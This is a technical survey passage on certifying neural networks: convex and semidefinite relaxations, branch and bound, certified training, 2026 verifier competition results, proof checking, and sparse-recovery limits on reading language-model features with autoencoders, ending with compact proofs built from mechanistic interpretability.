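Mao, Zhang and Vechev, in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ask whether describing enough units jointly would always give exact bounds. They prove that it would not, even for a method that computes the tightest convex description of every whole layer. Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes

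u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network returns |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. But no input produces u = (1, 1), and the network's smallest actual output is 1. A relaxation that passes only a convex set from one layer to the next therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the gap between the relaxation's bound and the true minimum 1,000 times larger.

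Treating several layers jointly does not remove the problem if each group can contain at most a fixed fraction of the network's layers, for any fraction below 100 per cent. Mao, Zhang and Vechev separate the two halves of such a network with layers that merely copy their inputs, using enough of them that no group spans both halves. The proof extends to smooth activation functions such as tanh. It allows the relaxation unlimited computing time within each group of layers, so it does not rely on P ≠ NP.

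Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that every ReLU network has an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The equivalent network has a polynomial number of extra units, which carry copies of the input forward. Computing that relaxation may be intractable, so the result doesn't make verification easy. But it does mean that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the relaxation bounds exactly, whereas single-neuron relaxations are exact only for networks that compute functions of one variable. For the maximum of any number of inputs, a relaxation that needs much less computation is exact if the network takes the maximum of two inputs, compares the result with the third, and so on.

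### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxation can escape the single-neuron barrier because it tracks products of values from different units. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the standard derivation. The condition y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

Similarly, an input x between 0 and 1 satisfies x² ≤ x. The verifier then replaces each product of variables with a matrix entry and drops the rank condition, as in the semidefinite bound on the nullspace constant in the previous section.

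For the maximum on the unit square, this improves the bound from 1.5 to about 1.207. To prove this, let a = 2x₁ − 1 and b = 2x₂ − 1, so that a² ≤ 1 and b² ≤ 1, and let p = (a + b)/2 and q = |a − b|/2. Then max(x₁, x₂) = (1 + p + q)/2. Since p² + q² = (a² + b²)/2 ≤ 1, p + q is at most √2, and the maximum is at most (1 + √2)/2.

| Upper bound | \|x\| on [−1, 1] | max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square |
|---|---|---|
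| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1.5 |
| Semidefinite | 1 | 1.207 |
| True value | 1 | 1 |

Triangle bounds can be tighter than semidefinite bounds when a layer has only one unit, according to the 2019 work on the convex barrier. Semidefinite bounds are also slow to compute. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), existing solvers take time that grows roughly as the cube of the problem size, which makes them impractical for even medium-sized networks.

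A stronger version uses the fact that many of these values cannot be negative. In the solution that reaches 1.207, the matrix entry for the product of 1 − x₁ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is about −0.07, although neither factor is ever negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation excludes this solution by requiring that the matrix have no negative entries or eigenvalues. It comes from *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022), which formulates ReLU verification exactly as a convex problem in which the matrix must equal BBᵀ for some B without negative entries. Even testing whether a given matrix has this form is NP-hard. Of the tractable substitutes for this condition, the doubly non-negative conditions require the least computation. In the 2022 experiments, omitting the condition on the entries produced errors of 100 to 10,000 times the true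 value.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, try to solve this relaxation faster. They write the large matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and optimise Y directly. This reduces the number of unknowns, but the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. The relaxed minimum is a valid lower bound because it never exceeds the true minimum, but the value at a local optimum can exceed both, so using it as a bound would be unsound. They therefore search for a dual certificate that the solution is globally optimal. They need to search because this relaxation has many valid sets of dual multipliers, and the set the solver returns may not prove optimality even when the solution is optimal.

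Zhang and colleagues report that, on 100 small ReLU networks, their bounds matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases. Solving time grew roughly linearly with network size for their method and roughly cubically for the standard solver. These results don't show that the bounds would remain this tight on networks with millions of weights.

### Branch and bound

The most successful complete verifiers combine a fast relaxation with case splitting, a method called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the network's output over the whole region and searches for a counterexample. It stops if the bound proves the claim or the search finds a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases and repeats these steps on each. The claim is proved once the verifier has proved it in every remaining case.

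The verifier can split either an input range or a unit. For the maximum, splitting the only ReLU gives one case with x₁ ≥ x₂, where the output is x₁, and one with x₁ ≤ x₂, where it is x₂. Both cases are linear and have an exact bound of 1, which no grid of small squares achieved. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers split units instead.

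Splitting every unstable unit makes the verifier complete, because a linear program bounds each resulting case exactly, but there can be exponentially many cases. An incomplete verifier stops at a fixed depth and returns "unknown". In practice, most branches end early because the bound only has to reach the threshold.

A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that computing exact bounds by splitting with a single-neuron relaxation requires at least as many cases as there are on-off patterns in the region. The best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more than that and sometimes needs far fewer. But each case takes longer with a tighter relaxation, and existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations.

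α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. For each split, it adds a multiplier to the linear bounds to account for the new restriction on z. It also adds cutting planes, which are linear conditions that remove impossible points from the relaxed set.

### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

A developer can also train a network to be easy to verify, much as an engineer can choose a matrix with low coherence. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst error over a box around each example image, whereas ordinary training lowers the error on the image itself. The bound is usually computed by interval propagation. Training on it favors weights that keep the intervals narrow, but leaves the network less freedom to separate the classes. Some methods reduce this restriction by combining the interval bound with the error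 on adversarially perturbed images.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that combine these two objectives. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven-layer | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
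| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven-layer | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven-layer | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs from ten classes, and networks with ordinary training routinely classify more than 95 per cent of them correctly. Certified training therefore lowers standard accuracy by more than ten percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by nearly forty at ε = 8/255. A change of eight brightness levels barely affects most people's ability to recognise a photograph.

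The first two rows of the table also show how the time limit affects comparisons. The wider network has lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many undecided images. Its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent, and that of the narrower network lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent, so either network could be the more robust one.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs one attack and then linear bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems but proved only 544 claims, partly because it took part in fewer benchmarks.

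The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third of the problems came from a single benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters. But the designers of some image benchmarks removed the cases that a basic CROWN bound could prove. The winner's results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
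| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | large parts of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small box around an image | 160 of 200 |

Progress on the older problems has been considerable. The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds per problem. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Every pixel can vary in some of its 18 problems but only one can in others, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable units usually matters more, and it falls as the input region shrinks.

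Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, are harder to verify because attention multiplies one computed value by another. If two values each range over [−1, 1], their product is 0 when both are 0, but the best linear bounds allow anything from −1 to 1 at that point. Attention also uses the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1 and needs its own relaxation.

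The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas language models in everyday use have billions. To make verification possible, their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation. The networks classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the claims allow changes of only ε = 1/255. Some of the image generators also contain transformers and are much larger, but they have just five inputs.

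The safeNLP benchmark involves language, but its proofs don't cover the language model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers. They cover only the network that classifies the result, which has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each question, the benchmark uses variants made by changing characters, changing words and rephrasing, and takes the smallest box that contains the resulting points. A proof covers every point in this box, including many that no sentence produces, but it doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose point falls outside the box.

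### One small box or the whole input domain

A robustness proof for one photograph covers a very small part of the input domain. With 3,072 pixel values and ε = 1/255, the box occupies about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images. Proofs for all 10,000 images in a test set still cover only a tiny fraction of that space. They support a statistical estimate of how often the classifier is robust on similar photographs, but prove nothing about a new photograph.

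A classifier with continuous scores that uses more than one class cannot be robust on its whole domain, because a small change to an input near a boundary between classes can change the answer. Claims about the whole domain must therefore concern other properties, such as a limit that an output should never exceed. In the Cersyve problems, for example, each network combines a controller, a model of the physical system and a safety certificate, and the claim is that the certificate's conditions hold in every state within the given limits. Six of the 12 claims were false, and the winner found a counterexample to each of the six.

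Extending a proof from a small box to the whole domain is harder because wider input ranges make more units unstable and widen the triangles. For the maximum, the error of the triangle bound is half the side of the square. Covering the domain with small boxes of side s keeps the error small, but d inputs need about (1/s)ᵈ boxes. With s = 0.1, that is a million boxes for six inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour image. A proof over the whole domain of a network with many inputs must therefore use some structure that lets it treat most of the domain at once.

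### Checking the verifier's own proofs

Verifiers are large programs, and some return incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype with a faulty routine for reporting counterexamples. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

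These counts can leave out false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, addresses this problem by including hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

Another remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a simpler program can check. Marabou, a verifier based on linear programming and case splitting, can do this. Its certificate is a tree of cases, and each leaf contains a proof that the remaining linear conditions contradict each other. For example, to prove that y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 1.1 on the unit square, the verifier assumes that y ≥ 1.1 and splits the ReLU unit, whose output is r, into its active and inactive cases.

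- If the unit is off, then r = 0, so y = x₂ ≤ 1, which is a contradiction.
- If it is on, then r = x₁ − x₂. Adding this equation to y = x₂ + r gives y = x₁ ≤ 1, which is also a contradiction.

The certificate lists the multipliers for the equations, which in the second case are 1 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory system of linear conditions. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and add up the equations using these multipliers. It doesn't have to solve a linear program or decide which unit to split.

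The first checker for these certificates was an unverified program that used rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one that uses exact arithmetic and proved it sound in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker addresses bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not rounding in the deployed network. On average, it took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking.

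Each leaf of these certificates takes polynomial time to check, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units, so the whole proof may not have polynomial length. The competition does not yet require proofs for claims that hold, but its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

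## Sparse-recovery conditions applied to features inside language models

The verifiers in the previous section bound a network's outputs without describing what its hidden units represent. Many interpretability researchers think a language model's internal state is a sparse combination of directions, which is the kind of signal that sparse recovery is designed to reconstruct.

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector h of d numbers, the activation, at every position in the text. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for one concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". With m features whose directions are a₁, …, a_m, the activation is

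h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m = Az,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and A is the dictionary, the matrix with the directions as its columns. A now has d rows and m columns, where the matrices of sparse recovery had m rows and n columns. Any one passage touches on few of the concepts that a model knows, so most entries of z should be zero. Working out z from h is then a sparse recovery problem with the activation as the measurements.

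In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When most features were active at once, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions. Superposition causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition is closely related to compressed sensing, which could recover the feature strengths from an activation with high probability if the feature directions were known. They also warned that it was very unclear how much of the toy models' behavior would carry over to real networks.

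Recovering features from a language model's activations differs from reconstructing a medical scan in two ways. First, engineers know the matrix A for a scanner, but researchers have to estimate a trained network's feature directions from its activations. Second, a hospital computer can solve a linear program for every scan, but the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the network can most easily use features that a single weighted sum can recover.

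The usual tool for estimating the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sparse combination of learned directions. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and, in the common TopK version, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder computes Az plus a fixed vector, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring this output close to the original activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40. These sizes are the running example.

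### Reading a feature with a single weighted sum

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same claim. Linear representation means that h = Az. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a probe bᵢ, a fixed vector whose inner product with h is within a tolerance ε of zᵢ.

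A poor linear reading of a feature is not evidence that the feature is missing, as an example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension, with h = z₁ − z₂. If they are independent and equally frequent, the best linear reading explains only half of the variance of each. But max(h, 0) gives z₁ exactly and max(−h, 0) gives z₂ exactly, unless both features are active and cancel out, which seldom happens when they are rare.

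A short argument from mutual coherence gives a number of dimensions that is enough to read every feature linearly, whichever k of them are active. Suppose each feature's direction aᵢ has length 1, its value zᵢ lies between −1 and 1, and its probe is aᵢ itself.

1. The reading is ⟨aᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where the sum runs over the other active features.
2. This sum has at most k terms, each no larger than the coherence μ, so the error is at most kμ. It stays within ε if μ ≤ ε/k.
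3. If the entries of A are ±1/√d with random signs, the chance that two given columns overlap by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so a suitable matrix exists once d ≥ 4·ln m/μ².
4. Substituting μ = ε/k gives d ≥ 4k²·ln m/ε².

So on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough for m features with k active at once. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea of superposition. But doubling k requires four times as many dimensions. Minimising the ℓ1 norm needs only on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions.

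Garg and colleagues prove that the factor k² is mostly unavoidable for linear probes and not a weakness of the coherence argument, which the Welch bound limits in any case. For any directions and any linear probes, d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Their proof constructs an input on which the probes fail when d is smaller.

1. Put all the inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ into an m × m matrix. Its rank is at most d.
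2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem on graphs turns this into a count of interfering pairs. There are so many that at least one probe picks up 2k other features by more than ε/k each.
4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. An input that activates exactly these k features pushes the reading off by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is inactive.

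Adding a bias and an activation function after the probe does not change this scaling much, because Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off and a probe that only has to determine whether a feature is on. However, the bound is asymptotic, and its proof requires m to exceed 5k³/ε². For k = 40 and ε = 1/2, this threshold is 1.28 million features, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary with 4,096 features.

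High coherence doesn't rule out linear reading either. In a simplified version of another construction by Garg and colleagues, every feature has the direction cᵢ + 3a, where a is a shared vector and the vectors cᵢ and a are nearly perpendicular unit vectors. Any two of these directions have a normalised overlap of about 0.9, so coherence certifies nothing beyond k = 1. But a probe along cᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the shared part, so it can still read feature i accurately. Linear reading depends on how much each probe overlaps with the other features' directions, and this overlap can be small even when the directions overlap heavily with one another.

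### One combination or every combination

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaces the worst case with a typical one. Fix a set of k active features first, and then draw all the directions at random. The interference in a reading is now a sum of k terms with random signs, which partly cancel. Its typical size is at most √(k/d), whereas k terms that all have the same sign add up in full. The chance that any of the m readings is off by more than ε is at most 2m·exp(−dε²/(2k)). If the activation contains no other noise, a failure probability of δ therefore requires only

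d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ),

which grows in proportion to k·log m.

The table shows the values of both formulas for k = 40. The tolerance is ε = 1/2 so that, when each feature is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 1/2 can distinguish the two values.

| Sufficient number of dimensions | m = 4,096 | m = 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of 40 features | 213,000 | 371,000 |
| One combination fixed in advance, δ = 1% | 4,400 | 6,300 |

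Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, far fewer than either formula requires. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 features, the formula for every combination covers k = 2 and Vompa's covers k = 7.

Both formulas are conservative, but a Gaussian approximation suggests that k = 40 still fails, at least for random directions read with their own transposes. Vompa compared an approximation of this kind with 40,000 simulated trials per setting and found it accurate when failures were rare. With 40 features at full strength, the interference has a standard deviation of √(40/768), or about 0.23. A threshold of 1/2 would then select about 58 inactive features along with nearly all of the 40 active ones. An SAE encoder can do better because training chooses its weights and biases, and because real features are rarely all at full strength. Vompa also points out that transformers can do iterative, nonlinear decoding.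 A language model could therefore use features that are packed too densely for a standard SAE to read.

The probability in Vompa's theorem comes partly from the random draw of the dictionary, so the theorem, like the one for Gaussian measurement matrices, does not certify any particular matrix. Training also does not draw the dictionary at random. Vompa notes that features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, in which case their interference adds up.

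Even for a truly random dictionary, the theorem allows some combinations to fail. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096, and 1 per cent of them is still 3 × 10⁹⁴. If inputs arrive at random, a failure rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable. But an attacker looking for an input that a monitor misreads can choose the combination, so only the guarantee for every combination helps against them.

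### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different directions and codes. Nelson and colleagues call stability across such runs a "bare minimum" requirement. If two runs find different mechanisms in the same network, they cannot both be right.

Even with a stable dictionary, two training runs could yield different concepts for the same activation. Suppose both runs learn the same four directions in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second. It is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth, since (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3). Both codes reproduce the activation exactly with two active features, but they have no active feature in common.

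Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for any k ≥ 2, there is a dictionary of unit-length directions with the following property. For every continuous k-sparse encoder, there is another continuous k-sparse encoder that meets the same limit on reconstruction error but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The one in the proof is extreme, since all its directions lie in a k-dimensional space, and a trained dictionary may be much better.

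RIP of order 2k, with any constant below 1, would rule out such ambiguity. For the Pythia dictionary, 2k = 80, and a direct check would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 columns. A general shortcut is unlikely because certifying RIP is NP-hard, even approximately.

Nelson and colleagues therefore restrict the condition to combinations of features that occur in the data. Let S be the set of features active in at least one of two random inputs. A dictionary A satisfies approximate RIP with constant δ if, for almost every such S, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every vector z that is zero outside S. Ordinary RIP requires these bounds for every set of 2k features, whether or not they ever occur together.

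The main theorem concerns two SAEs that both satisfy approximate RIP with δ below 1 and reconstruct every input to within some error ε. The data must also be varied enough. For example, each feature must be the only one shared by some pair of observed feature combinations. Under these conditions, the two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. The remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does.

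For k = 40 and inputs of length 1, the theorem's conditions require ε to be below about 0.007, even if all the directions in S are perpendicular. The typical error in the Pythia experiments is about 0.4, dozens of times larger. The theorem is a reason to expect better-conditioned dictionaries to give more stable codes, but it does not certify any of the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on real activations.

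After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used an AI model to help translate its proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They found that one of the assumptions about variety in the data was too weak, and replaced it. Lean has checked the central argument, but not the step that derives the argument's conditions from the new assumption.

### What the measurements show

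Nelson and colleagues measure approximate RIP by taking the 80 features with the largest encoder outputs on an input, forming the 80 × 80 matrix of their inner products, and averaging (λ − 1)² over its eigenvalues λ. The result, R, is zero if the 80 directions are perpendicular. Computing R for one input requires only 3,160 inner products, few enough to use R as a penalty during training.

The table gives their results on Pythia-160M for four designs. Agreement is the number of features that two training runs both activate on an input, divided by the number that at least one activates. The fourth column shows agreement when orthogonal matching pursuit, instead of the SAE's own encoder, computes the codes from the learned dictionaries.

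| SAE design | R | Agreement, own encoder | Agreement, matching pursuit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.166 |
| Signed TopK | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.177 |
| Signed TopK with penalty on R | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.179 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.148 |

For the standard TopK design, an agreement of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features. With the signed version, which also allows negative strengths, two runs share about 31.

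The penalty lowered R and improved the agreement under matching pursuit, as the theory suggests it should. But the agreement between the SAEs' own codes, which people use in practice, fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, an image model, the same penalty raised this agreement from 0.524 to 0.585.

The five-step encoder was nearly perfect on artificial data whose activations were sparse combinations of random directions. Two runs agreed at 0.997, and their dictionaries were almost identical. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the gap on real activations comes mostly from optimisation. It could also arise because real activations are not quite sparse combinations of 4,096 fixed directions, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

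R is also weaker than the condition it stands in for, because it averages over the eigenvalues, while δ depends on the one furthest from 1. Suppose that 79 of the 80 directions are perpendicular and the last is a copy of one of them. The eigenvalues are then 2, 0 and seventy-eight 1s, so R = 2/80 = 0.025, which is far better than any value in the table. Yet no method could tell the two identical features apart. The problem is milder for random directions. With 80 of them in 768 dimensions, R is only about 0.10, but the eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.75. δ is therefore near 0.75, above the limit of 0.707 in the best general theorem on recovery by ℓ1 minimisation.

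### Combinations that the data never contained

A better measurement would compute the worst eigenvalue for each sampled set, which is also quick, but it would still cover only combinations like those in the sample. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. These tokens supply at most 512 million sets of active features and about 10¹⁷ pairs of such sets, out of 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ possible sets of 80. The test is tractable because it omits nearly all of the possible sets that make RIP hard to check.

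This trade may be sensible for ordinary use, since most of the omitted combinations are nonsense that no text would produce. But the approximate RIP measurement is a statistical estimate for one distribution of texts, whereas a sufficient certificate covers every case in its scope. Nelson and colleagues say that their condition does not get around the NP-hardness of RIP, and that they cannot claim stability will extend beyond the training distribution.

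Unfamiliar combinations of features matter. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a reader understands at once although the two features rarely occur together. A prompt written to make a model misbehave may also combine features in ways that ordinary text does not. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about descriptions of a network that hold only on a narrow range of inputs. They argued that useful statements about safety have to hold on the full distribution and outside it.

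### How much coherence certifies for a learned dictionary

Mutual coherence covers every combination of features, including those that no text has produced. Computing it for 4,096 directions requires about 8.4 million inner products, which takes seconds. However, it can certify only small values of k.

By the Welch bound, any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the test k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 certifies at most k = 15, even for an ideal arrangement. Nelson and colleagues don't report the coherence of their dictionaries, but a lower bound can be calculated from their values of R. R equals 79 times the mean squared overlap within a set of 80 features. For the TopK dictionary, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore √(0.183/79), or 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Coherence is the largest overlap, so it is at least 0.048, and the test certifies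 at most k = 10. With the penalty, it certifies at most k = 13.

The true figure for a TopK dictionary is probably much lower. Unlike the signed design, a TopK dictionary usually allows no negative entries in its codes, so it needs separate columns for a concept and its opposite. According to Nelson and colleagues, earlier work found that trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite pairs of columns. A single pair with an overlap of −0.99 reduces the certified k to 1. The test is partly at fault, because two opposite features do no harm if they are never active together, as in the example with one shared dimension.

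| Dictionary with 768 rows and 4,096 columns | Certified k |
|---|---|
| Coherence, best conceivable arrangement | at most 15 |
| Coherence, TopK dictionary, judging by R | at most 10 |
| Coherence, random directions | usually 3 |
| Coherence, any dictionary with a pair at −0.99 | 1 |
| Iouditski and Nemirovski's linear program | at most 39 |
| Features that the SAE activates | 40 |

The limit of 39 is the √(2d) barrier for linear-programming certificates, so no dictionary of this shape could pass that test at k = 40, however it was trained. To certify every combination, a developer would have to activate fewer features per input, which usually makes the reconstruction worse, or find a stronger certificate. For random dictionaries, the conjectures about average-case hardness suggest that efficient certificates of RIP do not reach far beyond k = √d, which is about 28 here. A trained dictionary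 is not random, so a developer might be able to make its structure easier to certify, but none of these experiments tested this.

### From readable features to claims about behaviour

Certifying a dictionary at k = 40 would show that whenever an activation is a combination of at most 40 of the dictionary's directions, its code is unique and a suitable algorithm can find it. A monitor for a medical-advice feature, for example, would then distinguish that feature from a combination of other features.

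The certificate would not show that activations have this form. In the Pythia experiments, the four designs leave between 15 and 18 per cent of the squared length of the activations unexplained. The code would omit any concept in that remainder, and any concept that training never gave a column. A certificate about A also does not show that its columns match the concepts in their labels. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Codes can also score well on known concepts while being very unstable. In the tests by Nelson and colleagues, the four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at picking out known concepts, although the agreement between runs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

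A readable feature also need not play any part in what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem that certain random one-layer networks make the logical AND of every pair of their input features readable by a linear map. Nobody trained those networks to compute these ANDs, and nothing later in the network needs to use them. To show that a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

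Reading a model's features reliably cannot show that a behaviour is absent. Elhage and colleagues expect a model that represents the world well to represent deception too, if only because people write about it. Finding that feature would not prove that the model deceives anyone. A claim that it never deceives would have to be about the computations that use the feature.

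## Proofs that use an explanation of the network's mechanism

An explanation of how a network computes its output can make a proof about that output much shorter. For example, Bollig's three-unit network computes the maximum of two numbers, and two of its terms always add up to x₂. Given that fact, one line of algebra proves the network correct for every input.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain trained networks by working out which algorithm their weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using these explanations in formal proofs. They use an explanation only to choose which inputs to group together and which quantities to compute, and the proof assumes the worst case for everything else. Because the proof does not assume that the explanation is correct, a mistaken explanation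 can loosen the bound but cannot make it false.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and 32-dimensional activations. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all, and every certified bound can be compared with the exact accuracy. On average, the models answer 99.92 per cent of the inputs correctly.

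The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head also produces a list of 64 logits for each number, one for each possible answer, and averages the four lists using the weights. A direct path adds logits that depend only on the last number, and the model returns the answer with the largest total logit. Interpretability researchers call the part that sets the attention scores the QK circuit and the part that produces the head's logits the OV circuit.

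The trained model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. Each number above about 6 adds more to its own logit than to any other. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect.

### Covering many inputs with a few

Enumeration runs the model on every input, so its result is exact. A much shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. If we ignore the effects of position, the argument is as follows.

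1. Take the input (50, 7, 31, 12), whose correct answer is 50, and any wrong answer. For each number in the input, let dᵢ be the logit of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one, counting both that number's contribution and the direct path's. The correct answer beats the wrong one if the weighted average of the dᵢ is negative.
2. The weights are exp(sᵢ) divided by their total, where sᵢ is the attention score. Multiplying by this positive total doesn't change the sign, so the condition becomes Σ exp(sᵢ)dᵢ < 0. Each number now has its own term in the sum.
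3. Consider the simpler inputs (50, 7, 7, 12) and (50, 31, 31, 12). The sum for the original input is exactly the average of the sums for these two.
4. If both sums are negative, so is their average. A model that is right on both simpler inputs is therefore right on the original.

The full proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. It certifies an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, compared with an estimated 2⁴⁷ for enumeration. It leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, although a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

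The shorter proof's advantage over enumeration grows with the length of the input. For twenty numbers, there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs. Enumeration would take roughly 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the shorter proof certifies 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes. For a fixed range of numbers, the proof's running time grows as the square of the input length.

Steps 1 to 4 hold for any weights in this architecture, so this proof needs little knowledge of what the model learned. The main insight from the interpretation is that order hardly matters, which is why assuming the worst order weakens the result so little.

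### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

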